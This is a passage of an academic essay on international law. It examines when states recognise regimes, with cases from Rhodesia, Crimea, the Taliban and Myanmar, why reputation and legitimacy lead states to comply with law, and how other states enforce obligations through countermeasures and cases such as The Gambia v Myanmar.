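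The best evidence for the fiduciary account comes from the break-up of Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union. In December 1991 the European Community announced that it would recognise the new states if they respected the rule of law, democracy and human rights and guaranteed the rights of minorities. A commission of judges under the French lawyer Robert Badinter assessed the Yugoslav applicants. In January 1992 it found that Macedonia met the conditions and that Croatia had not yet fully provided for its minorities. Within days the Community recognised Croatia, as Germany had urged, but held back from recognising Macedonia because Greece objected to the name. So governments can write a test much like the fiduciary one, appoint competent people to apply it, and still ignore their findings.

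Fox-Decent and Criddle could reply that states sometimes recognise regimes that have no right to represent anybody. This reply is consistent, but it weakens their case somewhat, because they defend their principle as the best explanation of rules that states already accept. Recognition practice supports the principle in the extreme cases of regimes that rest on conquest or racial rule, but gives it little support for the many ordinary dictatorships.

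Wilson would base the test on what the population does instead of how well the government treats it. On her view, the sovereignty that outsiders recognise rests on the people's acquiescence, and effective control is evidence of that acquiescence. If a mass nonviolent movement withdraws it, that should have legal weight. One advantage is that states would not have to judge each other's governments. Oppenheim's law covered only "civilised" states, and European powers did much of the judging. But it is hard to tell acquiescence from fear in a country where the police shoot protesters, and her test would apply only after people had risked being shot.

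### A duty to refuse

States are usually free to recognise whomever they like, with one important exception: they may not recognise as lawful a situation created by a serious breach of a peremptory norm, or help to maintain it. This rule is in Article 41 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which set out what follows when a state breaks international law. The articles define a serious breach as a gross or systematic failure to comply with the norm. Article 41 also requires states to cooperate to end the breach by lawful means.

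The idea of non-recognition is older than the articles. In 1932 the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, announced that the United States would not recognise Japan's gains in Manchuria. For centuries, a conqueror who held territory long enough had acquired good title because other rulers accepted it. The duty of non-recognition is meant to prevent this, much as the law denies ownership to a buyer who knows that a car is stolen.

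This duty suits a world without a superior enforcer, since each state can perform it alone and with little effort. The drawback is that each state also decides for itself whether a serious breach has occurred. The duty is also narrow. It covers territory taken by aggression but not an ordinary coup, which breaks no peremptory norm, so other states may recognise the junta immediately.

### Rhodesia

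On 11 November 1965 the government of Ian Smith declared Southern Rhodesia independent of Britain to avoid majority rule. White settlers made up about a twentieth of the population and held nearly all the political power. The next day the Security Council called on all states not to recognise this "illegal racist minority regime".

Rhodesia looked like a state on the traditional test, since it had a population, a territory, a government in control and independence from other states. Yet no country ever recognised it, not even South Africa or Portugal, which helped it to trade. The regime got no UN seat, no recognised embassies and no loans from international lenders, and the Security Council also imposed sanctions. This is the strongest case for the fiduciary account, because control was not enough to win recognition for a regime that plainly did not govern on behalf of most of its people.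 A narrower explanation, however, is that states withheld recognition because the regime denied a colonial people its right to self-determination.

Smith's government survived for fourteen years, and the economy grew for much of the first decade. A guerrilla war, the end of Portuguese rule in neighbouring Mozambique and pressure from South Africa did more than non-recognition to bring the government down, but non-recognition affected what replaced it. In 1978 Smith made a deal with several moderate African leaders, and an election the following April produced a black prime minister, Abel Muzorewa. Whites kept a strong hold on the army, the police and the courts. If foreign governments had accepted this arrangement, it might have lasted. They did not, and Muzorewa and Smith went to London to negotiate with the guerrilla leaders. Zimbabwe became independent under majority rule on 18 April 1980.

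### Crimea

Russian soldiers took control of Crimea, a part of Ukraine, at the end of February 2014. The "Republic of Crimea" declared its independence on 11 March, and it held a referendum five days later, with the soldiers still there. Russia recognised Crimea as a sovereign state on 17 March and signed a treaty annexing it the next day. This recognition was part of the seizure because it supplied a "state" that could agree to join Russia.

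On 27 March 2014 the General Assembly voted by 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, to call on states not to recognise any change in Crimea's status. Only a handful of governments, such as North Korea's, have accepted the annexation. The others have not recognised Russia's title to the peninsula, and many refuse passports that Russia issues there. Russia itself kept its full standing as a state, along with its embassies, its UN seat and its Security Council veto.

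Non-recognition did not return Crimea to Ukraine or deter Russia from seizing more territory. In 2022 Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine, partly from Crimea, and announced the annexation of four more regions. The Assembly rejected the annexations by 143 votes to 5, a much larger majority than in 2014, but the fighting continued.

Some evidence suggests that Russia wants the title all the same. Citing the Financial Times, the Latvian news site nra.lv (2026) describes a plan from unofficial talks in autumn 2022. Russia would have withdrawn from most of the territory it occupied if Ukraine accepted Russian control of Crimea. Ukraine rejected it. The unofficial negotiators may not have been able to deliver what they offered, so this shows at most that people close to the talks thought recognition was worth giving up a good deal of land.

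The united refusal has also come under strain from Ukraine's side. An American peace plan that leaked in November 2025 provided for the United States and others to recognise Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as de facto Russian. A year later, *Russia-Ukraine peace talks gain momentum, but how close is deal?* (Özel Özcan, 2026) reported that the parties still disagreed about territory. If Ukraine did sign Crimea away, its signature would not automatically settle the legal question. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that a state obtains by unlawful force is void. The International Law Commission also wrote in its commentary on article 41 that a victim's acceptance, if the wrongdoer induced it, does not extinguish everyone else's interest in a just settlement. But few governments seem likely to insist on this once Ukraine itself has given up the claim.

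### The Taliban government

The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021 and soon controlled nearly all of Afghanistan, so it easily passes the traditional test for a government. Other states had no clear duty to refuse it recognition. Persecuting women on the Taliban's scale may well be a crime against humanity, which would breach a peremptory norm, but the persecution did not create the Taliban's hold on the country. Article 41 would more naturally bar states from accepting the persecution as lawful than from dealing with the regime as a government. States have therefore withheld recognition mostly as a policy, and have set conditions for granting it. In Prokerala's *Taliban admin yet to gain global recognition, except from Russia* (2026), a university lecturer lists the main conditions as an inclusive government, respect for human rights, and fulfilment of the commitments that the Taliban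 made to the United States at Doha in 2020.

The sums at stake were large for a poor country. Within days of the takeover, the International Monetary Fund suspended Afghanistan's access to about $440 million in new reserves, saying that it was unclear which government its members recognised. The United States froze about $7 billion that the Afghan central bank kept in New York.

The Taliban also asked for the UN seat. There was a precedent for refusing them, since the ambassador of the government they toppled had kept the seat when they last ruled, from 1996 to 2001 (The Express Tribune). The Credentials Committee postponed the decision in 2021, again in December 2022 along with decisions on Myanmar and Libya (The Express Tribune, 2022), and for a third time a year later. KabulNow's *UN Postpones Decision to Grant Afghanistan Seat to Taliban for Third Time* (2023) reports that the committee,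 which included Russia, China and the United States, agreed to the third postponement without a vote. Postponing lets the committee keep the Taliban out without explaining which principle it is applying.

A mission appointed by the fallen republic still holds Afghanistan's UN seat. *Afghanistan's UN Mission Calls for Inclusive Political Process* (Rahmati, 2026) reports that the mission was warning of terrorist groups and rising insecurity on 5 December 2026. In November, Ariana News' *Afghanistan marks 80 years of UN membership amid ongoing dispute over representation* (2026) reported that the Taliban was still asking for its own nominee to take over. Around the fifth anniversary of the takeover, a UN spokesman told journalists that member states had no process or discussion under way about recognising the Taliban, according to Radio Azadi.

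Outside the UN, the refusal to recognise the Taliban has weakened. Russia took the Taliban off its list of terrorist organisations in April 2025 and recognised it as Afghanistan's government that July. Less than a week later, the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for the Taliban's supreme leader and its chief justice for persecuting women and girls. No other country has followed Russia, but China, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan have accepted Taliban ambassadors. Formally receiving an ambassador would once have counted as recognition, but China insists that it has not recognised the Taliban government. About two dozen countries have some form of direct tie with the Taliban, according to Prokerala's *Days after celebrating 5 years of uninterrupted rule in Afghanistan* (2026).

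None of this pressure has softened the Taliban's rule over women. The regime shut girls out of secondary school, then women out of universities, and barred women from most jobs. Andisha (2026), an ambassador of the fallen republic, argues in *A System Working* that the Taliban's failure to win a seat after five years shows that the system works. He is right that other states have denied the Taliban a kind of legitimacy it badly wants. But he also reports that its compliance with Afghanistan's obligations has got worse, so the policy has failed to improve its behaviour.

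The Washington Institute's *Five Years of Taliban Diplomacy* blames the states that gave the Taliban recognition or ambassadors without asking for significant concessions. It argues that the United States can still apply pressure through Afghanistan's UN seat, Treasury licences and the financing of projects in Central Asia. This may be too hopeful, because the Taliban's leaders might have refused to reopen schools to girls even if every state had insisted on it. They made no concessions on such matters in the 1990s, when only three countries recognised them. The record since 2021 does not show whether united pressure would have worked, because the regime never faced it for long.

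### Newcomers, established powers and the people in between

Rhodesia and the Taliban were seeking recognition, and a government that already has it is much harder to threaten. Green describes a strong presumption that an existing state continues to exist. Poland remained a state throughout the German and Soviet occupation, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Syria remained states during years when their governments had lost control of much of the country. The presumption protects weak states from neighbours who would like to declare that they no longer exist. It also means that a state cannot lose its statehood by abusing its people. South Africa denied its black majority the vote, as Rhodesia did, but it had joined the United Nations as a founding member in 1945. From 1974 the General Assembly refused to seat its delegates, yet South Africa remained a member and dozens of governments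 kept their embassies there.

Recognition also constrains a regime less once it has been granted. A regime can promise to protect a minority, win recognition, and then break the promise. Other states can respond by cutting off relations or backing a rival government, but they rarely do so over the regime's treatment of its own citizens.

Myanmar is a partial exception because its generals never got its UN seat. They overthrew the elected government in February 2021, but that government's ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun, stayed on at the UN. In September 2026 the military-backed government again called him illegitimate, according to The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar says UN envoy illegitimate ahead of credentials decision* (2026). The UN nevertheless kept him at the start of December, two weeks after the International Court of Justice found that Myanmar had committed genocide. China and Russia, which support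 the generals, both sit on the credentials committee (Radio Free Asia, 2026). The Court, however, had let the generals' representatives speak for Myanmar since 2022, because a case needs someone to answer for the state. Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026), a statement by groups that had campaigned for this result, welcomes the decision but acknowledges that the seat does not protect civilians from airstrikes or forced conscription.

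Non-recognition can also harm the people it is meant to help. In 1970 an English court refused to accept a Rhodesian divorce because the judge who granted it held office under Smith's illegal constitution. The couple had done nothing wrong, and Britain had to change its rules to help people in their position. The International Court of Justice allowed for such cases in its 1971 opinion on Namibia, which lets other states accept acts such as the registration of births, deaths and marriages when ignoring them would only hurt the inhabitants.

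Money is harder to deal with than marriage certificates. The frozen Afghan reserves belong to a central bank that the whole economy depended on, and the country is very poor. The Security Council was due to discuss Afghanistan in December 2026 amid worsening hunger (Rahmati, 2026, *UN Security Council to Review Afghanistan Crisis in December*). The freeze is only one of several causes of the hunger, since the Taliban's bans took away many women's wages and donors have cut aid. Afghans have not gained much of a voice in exchange. Their representative in New York did not address the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, the sixth year in a row that Afghanistan did not speak (Rahmati, 2026, *Afghanistan Absent From UN General Assembly Podium for Sixth Consecutive Year*).

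In 2022 the United States moved half of the $7 billion into a fund in Switzerland meant to benefit Afghans while keeping the money out of the Taliban's hands. Arrangements like this, and the exception for births and marriages, let outsiders help people without recognising their rulers. They also make non-recognition easier for the rulers to bear, because a regime can go without a UN seat for longer if foreigners pay for its clinics.

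## Reputation and the cost of losing legitimacy

Even a state with a secure seat at the United Nations needs other states to sign agreements with it, lend it money and support its proposals. If it breaks a rule, they may become less willing to do so for two reasons. They may expect it to break its promises to them as well, which is a loss of reputation. They may also stop regarding its decisions as rightful and so stop complying with those they dislike, which is a loss of legitimacy.

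### Trust and deference

Andrew Guzman, an American law professor, set out the best-known account of reputation in *How International Law Works* (2008). He assumes that states are selfish and have no particular affection for international law. In the political scientist Thompson's summary of the theory, three things can still make them comply: the fear that others will stop cooperating in return (reciprocity), the fear of punishment (retaliation), and the need to look trustworthy in order to find partners later (reputation).

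Reputation differs from the other two because it works even if nobody means to punish the state. Suppose Upland breaks its river treaty with Lowland to fill its reservoir early. A third country about to build a railway with Upland might now ask for payment in advance, only to protect itself, whether or not it cares about Lowland's farmers.

In *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988), the international lawyer Thomas Franck found it surprising that nations ever obey international law, because so little coercion supports it. Yet most states follow the rules much of the time, sometimes against their short-term interest. In *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, he explained this partly by legitimacy, which he defined as the quality that leads people to believe a rule is fair because it was made and applied by "right process". He drew on Tom Tyler's research into why Americans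 obey the law. Tyler found that people feel committed to a law if they think the authority behind it has a right to tell them what to do, whether or not they risk punishment.

Franck wrote mainly about the legitimacy of rules, but the idea extends to whoever applies them. If Upland chaired a river commission and bent its procedures to favour the dam, other members might stop accepting the chair's rulings, including ones they would previously have obeyed despite disliking them. Upland would then have to persuade, pay or threaten them each time it wanted them to comply.

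A state can lose either trust or respect without losing the other. A government that pays every debt and carries out every threat may be reliable but widely hated. One that breaks a treaty nearly everyone considers unjust may lose some trust but little respect.

The difference between losing reputation and losing legitimacy matters for fiduciary duties. A bank that knows how a government treats prisoners still knows little about whether it will repay a loan, so the fear of losing reputation mostly protects people the state will want to deal with again. The fear of losing legitimacy could protect the prisoners too, if outsiders care about them. But Franck's "right process" is a narrower idea than the fiduciary criterion of legitimacy, which depends on whom a state acts for. He treated justice as a separate part of fairness, so a rule can be legitimate in his sense and still leave out somebody's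 interests.

### When a breach pays

Game theorists describe the choice facing a selfish state with a simple condition. Breaking a rule brings a one-time gain, *G*. From the next period on, other states cooperate less, which costs the lawbreaker *L* in each period. It values each period at a fraction *d* of the one before, so the future losses are worth *Ld* + *Ld*² + *Ld*³ and so on, which adds up to *L* × *d*/(1 − *d*). The state complies when

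*G* ≤ *L* × *d*/(1 − *d*).

If a state gains 10 by breaking a rule and loses 2 in each period, with a *d* of 0.9, its future loss is 2 × 9 = 18, so it complies. If it needs other states only half as much, so that *L* is 1, the loss falls to 9 and it breaks the rule, even though the rule and the harm to the victim are the same.

The loss of 18 also assumes that other states never forgive. If they return to normal after seven periods, the loss is about 9.4 and the state breaks the rule, but if they wait eight, it is about 10.2 and the state complies. An even chance of hiding the breach halves the expected loss from 18 to 9. A government that may soon lose office also discounts the future more heavily. If it has a one-in-five chance of losing power in each period and does not care what happens afterwards, its *d* drops from 0.9 to 0.72 and the expected loss falls to about 5.

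The condition covers both reputation and legitimacy, because *L* can include lost trade and lost deference. It leaves out officials who obey a rule because they think they should, without working out whether a breach would be worthwhile. Franck thought such officials mattered, and one cannot show that they don't exist by using a theory that assumes selfishness.

### Three centuries of lending

Government borrowing is a good place to look for the effect of reputation, because a bond sets an amount and a date, and everyone can see a missed payment. Tomz (2007), in *Reputation and International Cooperation*, used archives in nine countries to study three centuries of lending to governments. In his account, investors are wary of a new borrower and offer better terms as it builds a record of repayment. They change their minds about a government when it surprises them by defaulting in good times,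 for example, or paying in a crisis.

Tomz found strong support for this account and surprisingly little for its rivals. Each lender looked at a government's record and decided for itself whether to lend. Creditors had not made governments pay by threatening military action, imposing trade sanctions or colluding to deny them future loans. The consequences of default could be severe. Of sixteen governments that defaulted between 1820 and 1870, only Greece borrowed while still in default, and it needed guarantees from Britain, France and Russia.

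Modern defaulters seem to find new lenders sooner. In *Beyond Market Exclusion*, Graf von Luckner and Horn (2025) find that about two thirds of defaulters borrowed again within a year, and that the median wait was nine months. They argue that earlier estimates, which put the typical exclusion from the market at three to seven years, are far too long. They assembled data on 54,881 loans and bonds from private foreign creditors to public borrowers in 120 developing and emerging economies between 1970 and 2020. Because the data cover each creditor separately, they could see new loans even when a country's total debt was shrinking. Earlier researchers had mostly looked at total debt, which falls whenever repayments exceed new loans.

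Default still severely reduced countries' access to credit. On average, more than half of a defaulting country's private creditors never lent to it again. New credit fell by 53 percent on average and by about 90 percent in the fourth year. It took more than a decade to recover fully. Defaulters came to depend on a smaller group of lenders that specialise in countries in trouble.

These results fit the condition for compliance better than the older view that default shuts a government out of the market. Being shut out for nine months would deter hardly anyone, and Graf von Luckner and Horn show that, in the standard models, it is too short to explain how much countries borrow. Losing half of one's new credit for a decade is a much stronger reason to pay. But a default also reveals that an economy is weak, and a bank may avoid a poor borrower, even one it considers honest. The data therefore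 do not prove that lenders left because they thought the government dishonest.

Economists also disagree about how default affects later borrowing. Catão and Mano (2015), in *To Pay the Piper*, find that defaulters pay higher interest, and for longer, than earlier studies had suggested, and they think this explains why most governments try so hard to avoid default. Graf von Luckner and Horn find only moderate increases in borrowing costs but a much larger fall in credit. Either way, default hurts governments, yet 107 sovereign borrowers defaulted 248 times between 1820 and 2012. Many of them could not easily have paid, and the threat of a bad reputation does little to deter a government that lacks the money to repay its debts.

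Debt is also an unusually favourable case for reputation, because a default hurts the same people the government will ask for its next loan, and they have their own money at stake. Upland will never ask Lowland's farmers for a loan, so they cannot punish it by refusing one.

### One reputation or many

Reputation would protect the farmers better if a state that treated them badly lost trust everywhere. The same issue arises in the theory of debt. *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt* (Kehoe and Cole, 1997) starts with a country that can save money abroad whatever its past conduct. Such a country can default, save what it would have repaid, and live off the savings when a harvest fails. Staying on good terms with bankers benefits it only briefly, so *L* in the condition above soon shrinks to zero and the wish to borrow again cannot make it repay.

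Kehoe and Cole's solution is that a country has many relationships that depend on trust. If cheating its bankers also makes trading partners and allies suspicious, the country loses benefits that its savings cannot replace.

George Downs and Michael Jones, in a 2002 article on reputation and compliance, doubted that suspicion spreads this far. They argued that a state has many reputations. It may keep its trade agreements scrupulously because its exporters need them, and neglect an environmental treaty that is expensive and has little support at home. Trading partners who understand this have no reason to treat a breach of the environmental treaty as a warning about the trade agreements, so a state that chooses carefully can break some rules without losing their trust.

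In survey experiments in South Korea and the United States, people who learned that South Korea had broken one kind of international obligation expected it to break similar ones, but the effect weakened as the subject became less closely related. If governments reason the same way, a broken river treaty might damage Upland's chances of another environmental agreement but barely affect its defence pacts.

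Downs and Jones's argument is a bigger problem for fiduciary duties than for Guzman's account of trade or borrowing, where a breach and its likely consequences concern the same subject. The duty most similar to a state's duty not to torture its own prisoners is another duty toward people without power. Trading partners don't expect the state to treat them as it treats its prisoners, so they don't withhold a deal for that reason.

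### Rules that people find hard to evade

Legitimacy does not depend on such predictions, so it could work where reputation fails. Franck tried to say what makes a rule legitimate enough to influence governments that would prefer to ignore it. He named four qualities:

- Determinacy means that the rule has a clear meaning.
- Symbolic validation means that ceremony or pedigree marks the rule as authoritative, as royal assent does for a British statute.
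- Coherence means that the rule treats like cases alike and fits the principles behind other rules.
- Adherence means that the rule came about in the way the community's own rules about lawmaking require.

His example of determinacy is the seabed. A 1958 convention let a coastal state claim the continental shelf to a depth of 200 metres, or beyond that as far as anyone could exploit its resources. As drilling improved, the boundary could move almost anywhere. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention replaced this with measured distances and criteria as specific as sediment thickness. A government that wants more seabed than the newer rule allows has to break it openly, whereas it could interpret the old one to suit itself.

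The fiduciary criterion does poorly on this test because it gives no firm answer in many hard cases. A specific duty to publish plans for a dam would probably influence Upland more.

Franck also used Nicaragua's case against the United States as an example. When the United States accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1946, it added the Connally reservation, which excluded domestic matters and let the United States decide what was domestic. The State Department's lawyers considered using the reservation to stop the case. It looked like an absolute defence, but they chose not to use it and made other arguments against the Court's authority.

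The choice suits Franck's theory, since hardly anyone would have believed that military activities in another country were a domestic matter. But what happened next gives the theory little support. The Court ruled in November 1984 that it could hear the case. In January 1985 the United States called the dispute "an inherently political problem" and took no further part in the proceedings. Concern for legitimacy may have affected which excuse the government used, but it did not make the government stop supporting the contras.

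Diplomatic immunity shows how hard it is to tell whether a state follows a rule because it considers the rule legitimate or because doing so serves its interests. In 1987 Congress considered a bill to let American courts try some foreign diplomats and embassy staff for violent crimes. The State Department opposed it, and its representative gave Congress two reasons, both of which she may well have believed. She said the bill would violate the country's international obligations, which is close to Franck's view, and that it would invite more harmful treatment of Americans abroad, which is close to Guzman's.

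Researchers have used surveys to separate these motives by varying only what they tell people about the law. In experiments that Tomz reported in a 2008 paper on reputation and international law, American voters and members of the British Parliament were far more likely to oppose a policy that would break international law than an otherwise identical one that would not. Geoffrey Wallace asked Americans whether they supported torturing people for information in the war on terror, and told a random half that torture would violate the country's legal commitments. That half was roughly 6 percent less likely to support it.

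*Preferences and Compliance with International Law*, a 2021 paper by Chilton and Linos, reviews studies of how legal arguments affect public opinion. In the United States, these arguments raised support for compliance by 4 to 20 percentage points, among Republicans as well as Democrats. One study found similar responses in India and Australia. Results were more mixed elsewhere, including in Israel and Turkey, and researchers reported some backlash where international law was a bitter political issue.

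The experiments may understate the effect of the law, because many people in the comparison group already know that torture is illegal. They may also overstate its importance, since a person can disapprove of a policy in a survey and then forget about it. The surveys are also a limited test of Franck's theory, because nearly all of them asked citizens about their *own* government's conduct. The answers bear on what domestic audiences will tolerate, but a state's loss of legitimacy among other states depends on foreign officials. Disapproval in a survey is weak evidence that a foreign minister would refuse to support the lawbreaker in a vote.

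### Naming and shaming

Human rights groups, the United Nations and foreign governments publicise abuses to try to make the governments responsible lose legitimacy. *Sticks and Stones* (2008), by the American political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton, used data on 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 to test whether this works. After the United Nations, non-governmental organisations or the press singled them out, some governments improved political rights, but many went on killing and torturing, and some did more of it.

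Hafner-Burton gave two explanations. A government can promise an election fairly quickly but may be unable to control its police. It may also hold the election to satisfy critics and then use violence to win. In the second case, outside pressure changes the method of repression without protecting the opposition.

Activists direct their campaigns at countries where conditions are getting worse, so if repression rises after a campaign, it might have risen anyway. Hafner-Burton's results are therefore strong evidence that shaming does not reliably reduce abuse, but weaker evidence that it causes abuse. In a 2012 study of genocides and mass political killings, however, Matthew Krain found that international criticism was followed by less severe killing.

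Shaming can also cost a government money. James Lebovic and Erik Voeten found in 2009 that countries condemned by the UN's human rights commission received less multilateral aid, especially from the World Bank. Chilton and Linos mention this finding but judge that publicity and occasional lending cuts are usually too weak to produce strong compliance.

The effect of criticism seems to depend a lot on who makes it. Rochelle Terman and Voeten studied the Universal Periodic Review, in which every member of the United Nations has to listen to other members' recommendations on its human rights record and say which it accepts. They found in 2018 that governments go easier on their friends, but that a government is more likely to accept criticism when it comes from a friend. We would expect this from the compliance condition, since a friend has much more cooperation left to withdraw than an enemy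 does. Unfortunately, this means the states with the most influence are the least inclined to use it. A government can also accept a recommendation and then do nothing about it.

In *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), Terman argues that criticism from a rival can make matters worse, because the accused government gains support at home by standing up to it. In Uganda, for example, President Yoweri Museveni signed a harsh law against homosexuality in February 2014, a week after Barack Obama had warned that it would complicate relations between the two countries. Museveni's government said he had wanted to sign it in front of the international press to show Uganda's independence from Western pressure. In terms of the condition, the criticism had increased *G*, the gain from the breach.

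A powerful state can also attack its accuser. In November 2017 a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court asked to investigate alleged American war crimes in Afghanistan. In September 2018 John Bolton, the American national security adviser, called the court "illegitimate". *Strategies of Contestation* used a survey experiment to test how well governments can defend themselves against accusations of breaking the rules on torture, trade and chemical weapons. It found that the right response can reduce the public backlash and even turn an accusation to a government's advantage, but that its supporters' views on foreign policy limit which responses will work.

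Criticism damages a government's legitimacy only if the audience trusts the critic more than the government, and the government has many ways to influence that audience.

### Would they have done it anyway?

Goldsmith and Eric Posner argued in *The Limits of International Law* that most apparent compliance is either coinciding interest, where each state does what it would have done without any rule, or the result of pressure from a stronger state. They accepted that two states sometimes cooperate or coordinate for mutual benefit, but argued that a sense of legal obligation adds nothing.

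One of Goldsmith and Posner's examples is the old custom that navies do not seize coastal fishing boats in wartime. In 1900 the United States Supreme Court relied on this custom when it held that the US Navy had unlawfully seized two Cuban fishing boats, the *Paquete Habana* and the *Lola*. Goldsmith and Posner studied the custom's history and found that navies had mostly left fishing boats alone because the boats were worth little and navies had more important uses for their warships. Navies often did seize fishing boats when they had a military reason to.

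Goldsmith and Posner use reputation to explain cooperation between pairs of states, but they doubt that it has much effect in treaties with many members, such as human rights treaties. A breach of these treaties often harms no other member in particular, and each member would rather leave the response to someone else. Their scepticism is hard to dismiss, because a state's good conduct alone does not show that a rule caused it.

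Telling these accounts apart requires cases in which a government's interests change but the rule does not. If interest explains everything, a government that begins to gain from a breach will commit one whether or not it ever accepted the rule. If reputation matters, governments that accepted the rule will hold back more often than those that did not, but only while others can see what they do and can withhold something they want. If legitimacy matters for its own sake, some officials will comply even when nobody would find out, and outsiders will react differently to two breaches that are equally good evidence of unreliability if they think only one was wrong.

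Research on the International Monetary Fund comes close to the first of these tests. Members that accept Article VIII of the Fund's agreement undertake not to restrict payments for everyday foreign transactions such as imports. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that these states restricted payments less often than states that had not accepted it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that most of the difference came from who signed, because states tend to accept the obligation once they are already in a position to comply. Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi and Camber Warren found in 2009 that the commitment made restrictions less likely even when a later government had different economic preferences from the one that signed.

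That result is evidence against the view that states comply only when their interests already coincide with the rule. It does not show whether the later governments feared for their credit or felt bound by the rule. Powerful foreign businesses also have a stake in payments for imports that they seldom have in the treatment of prisoners.

Concern for reputation can lead a government to hide its torture of prisoners rather than end it. In *Torture and Democracy* (2007), the political scientist Darius Rejali traced the spread of methods that leave few marks, such as electric shocks, forced standing and near-drowning. He found that police turned to them where journalists, courts and human rights monitors were watching. A government indifferent to exposure would have had no reason to change its methods.

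## Enforcement by other states: countermeasures, sanctions and exclusion

In peer enforcement, states of the same legal rank as a lawbreaker deliberately hurt it by cutting its trade, freezing its money abroad or excluding it from shared institutions until it changes course. A bank that stops lending to a government after a default, by contrast, is protecting its own money. Peer enforcement is the closest states can come to a court's power over a trustee, but each state chooses whether to take part and has its own interests.

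### Who may complain

If Upland's dam ruins Lowland's harvest, Lowland may complain because it suffered the harm. If Upland tortures its own prisoners, no other state has lost anything, and the prisoners cannot take a case to the International Court of Justice. Nobody can complain, then, unless some uninjured state has a right to do so, which lawyers call standing.

The International Court of Justice (1970) first suggested such a right in Barcelona Traction, a case about a Canadian electricity company that operated in Spain. Belgium, which said that most of the company's shareholders were Belgian, sought reparation after a Spanish court declared the company bankrupt. The Court rejected Belgium's claim because the right to claim for harm to a Canadian company belonged to Canada. In passing, it contrasted such claims with obligations owed to all, in which every state has a legal interest.

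The remark was a dictum, meaning the Court did not need it to decide the case, and it left unclear whether a state with a "legal interest" could sue. Chen (2026) notes in *Identification of Erga Omnes Standing* that the Court has mentioned duties owed to all in some cases without linking them to standing. But in 2012 it let Belgium sue Senegal for failing to prosecute Hissène Habré, a former dictator of Chad. Both countries had joined the Torture Convention, and the Court held that each party to it has an interest in the others' compliance.

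The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set the general rules on which states may complain of a breach. Under article 42, a state counts as injured mainly if the wrongdoer owed the duty to it individually, or if the breach of a wider duty specially affects it. Article 48 lets other states complain too, if the duty is owed to a group they belong to and protects the group's collective interest, or if it is owed to the international community as a whole. They may demand that the wrongdoer stop, promise not to repeat the breach, and make reparation to the injured state or to "the beneficiaries of the obligation breached". An uninjured state can therefore act for those beneficiaries, much as a relative might sue a dishonest trustee on a child's behalf.

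### The Gambia's case

The Gambia, a small West African country, used this right against Myanmar in November 2019. Myanmar objected that the real applicant was the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, an association of mostly Muslim states that cannot appear before the Court. In its 2022 judgment on preliminary objections, *Application of the Genocide Convention*, the Court rejected this objection because The Gambia had sued in its own name. It also held that any party to the Genocide Convention may sue another over genocide, even without a special interest and regardless of the victims' nationality. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) gives the vote as fifteen to one.

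On 19 November 2026 the Court found, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide. This was its first such finding against a state. In 2007 it had held only that Serbia failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. According to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026), the judges put the number of Rohingya killed at about 10,000. They ordered Myanmar to let the survivors return safely, punish those responsible, and pay compensation. Later proceedings will set the amount. Myanmar has two years to report on what it has done.

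The Court had never before ordered reparation at the request of a state that was not itself injured, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026). The International Law Commission had admitted that the part of article 48 allowing such claims was partly a proposal for developing the law, and Myanmar had pointed out that states hardly ever used it. That objection will be much harder to make after the judgment. But the judges refused The Gambia's most ambitious request, an order that Myanmar give all Rohingya citizenship.

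The six dissenting judges thought that, even if the evidence were fully proven, intent to destroy the group would not be the only reasonable inference from it, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) explains. The nine-to-six judgment binds Myanmar as firmly as a unanimous one would, but governments reluctant to act can now cite the dissents.

A state with standing also needs the other state's consent to the court's jurisdiction. The Gambia could sue Myanmar because Myanmar had accepted the Genocide Convention's clause on disputes. China and the United States joined the convention with reservations to that clause, so The Gambia could not have brought the same case against either.

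### Acting without a court

The ICJ can do little to enforce its orders against Myanmar, so enforcement depends heavily on other states. Before the judgment, the Special Advisory Council's *Navigating the Forthcoming ICJ Judgment in The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) urged Southeast Asian governments to reassess their economic relations with Myanmar and advised supportive states on trade and sanctions.

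Many sanctions need no special legal permission. A state may stop giving aid or withdraw a favour whenever it likes. In 1997 the European Union withdrew Myanmar's tariff preferences because of forced labour, and restored them in 2013. Lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act a retorsion.

A countermeasure goes further. It is a non-forcible but otherwise unlawful act that a state takes in response to another's breach, to induce compliance. If a treaty lets Upland's airline fly over Lowland, Lowland may suspend that right in response to the dam, even though the treaty has nothing to do with rivers. *The Countermeasures of Others* (Jackson and Paddeu, 2024) sets out the conditions. Lowland must first call on Upland to comply and, unless the matter is urgent, give notice and offer to negotiate. The measure must be temporary, reversible and proportionate. Lowland may not use force, violate fundamental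 human rights or break a peremptory norm, so it could not torture Upland's citizens even if Upland had tortured Lowland's.

These rules apply to injured states. The Commission's draft of 2000 would also have let uninjured states take countermeasures over serious breaches of duties owed to all, but several governments objected. Article 54 of the final text merely preserves the right of such states to take "lawful measures", which leaves open whether their countermeasures are lawful. The Gambia's case did not settle this either, because, as Kress (2022) noted in *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Kress*, the question was not before the Court.

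States have taken countermeasures a few times over wrongs that did not injure them directly. In 1986 the United States immediately suspended South African Airways' landing rights because of apartheid, in breach of an aviation agreement between the two countries. In 1998 Britain banned Yugoslav flights without the year's notice it had promised, arguing that Slobodan Milošević had forfeited the right to that notice through his human rights record. The International Law Commission called the practice limited and embryonic. In *Third-Party Countermeasures in International Law* (2017), Martin Dawidowicz found enough practice to conclude that the law permits such measures, but Jackson and Paddeu still describe the point as controversial.

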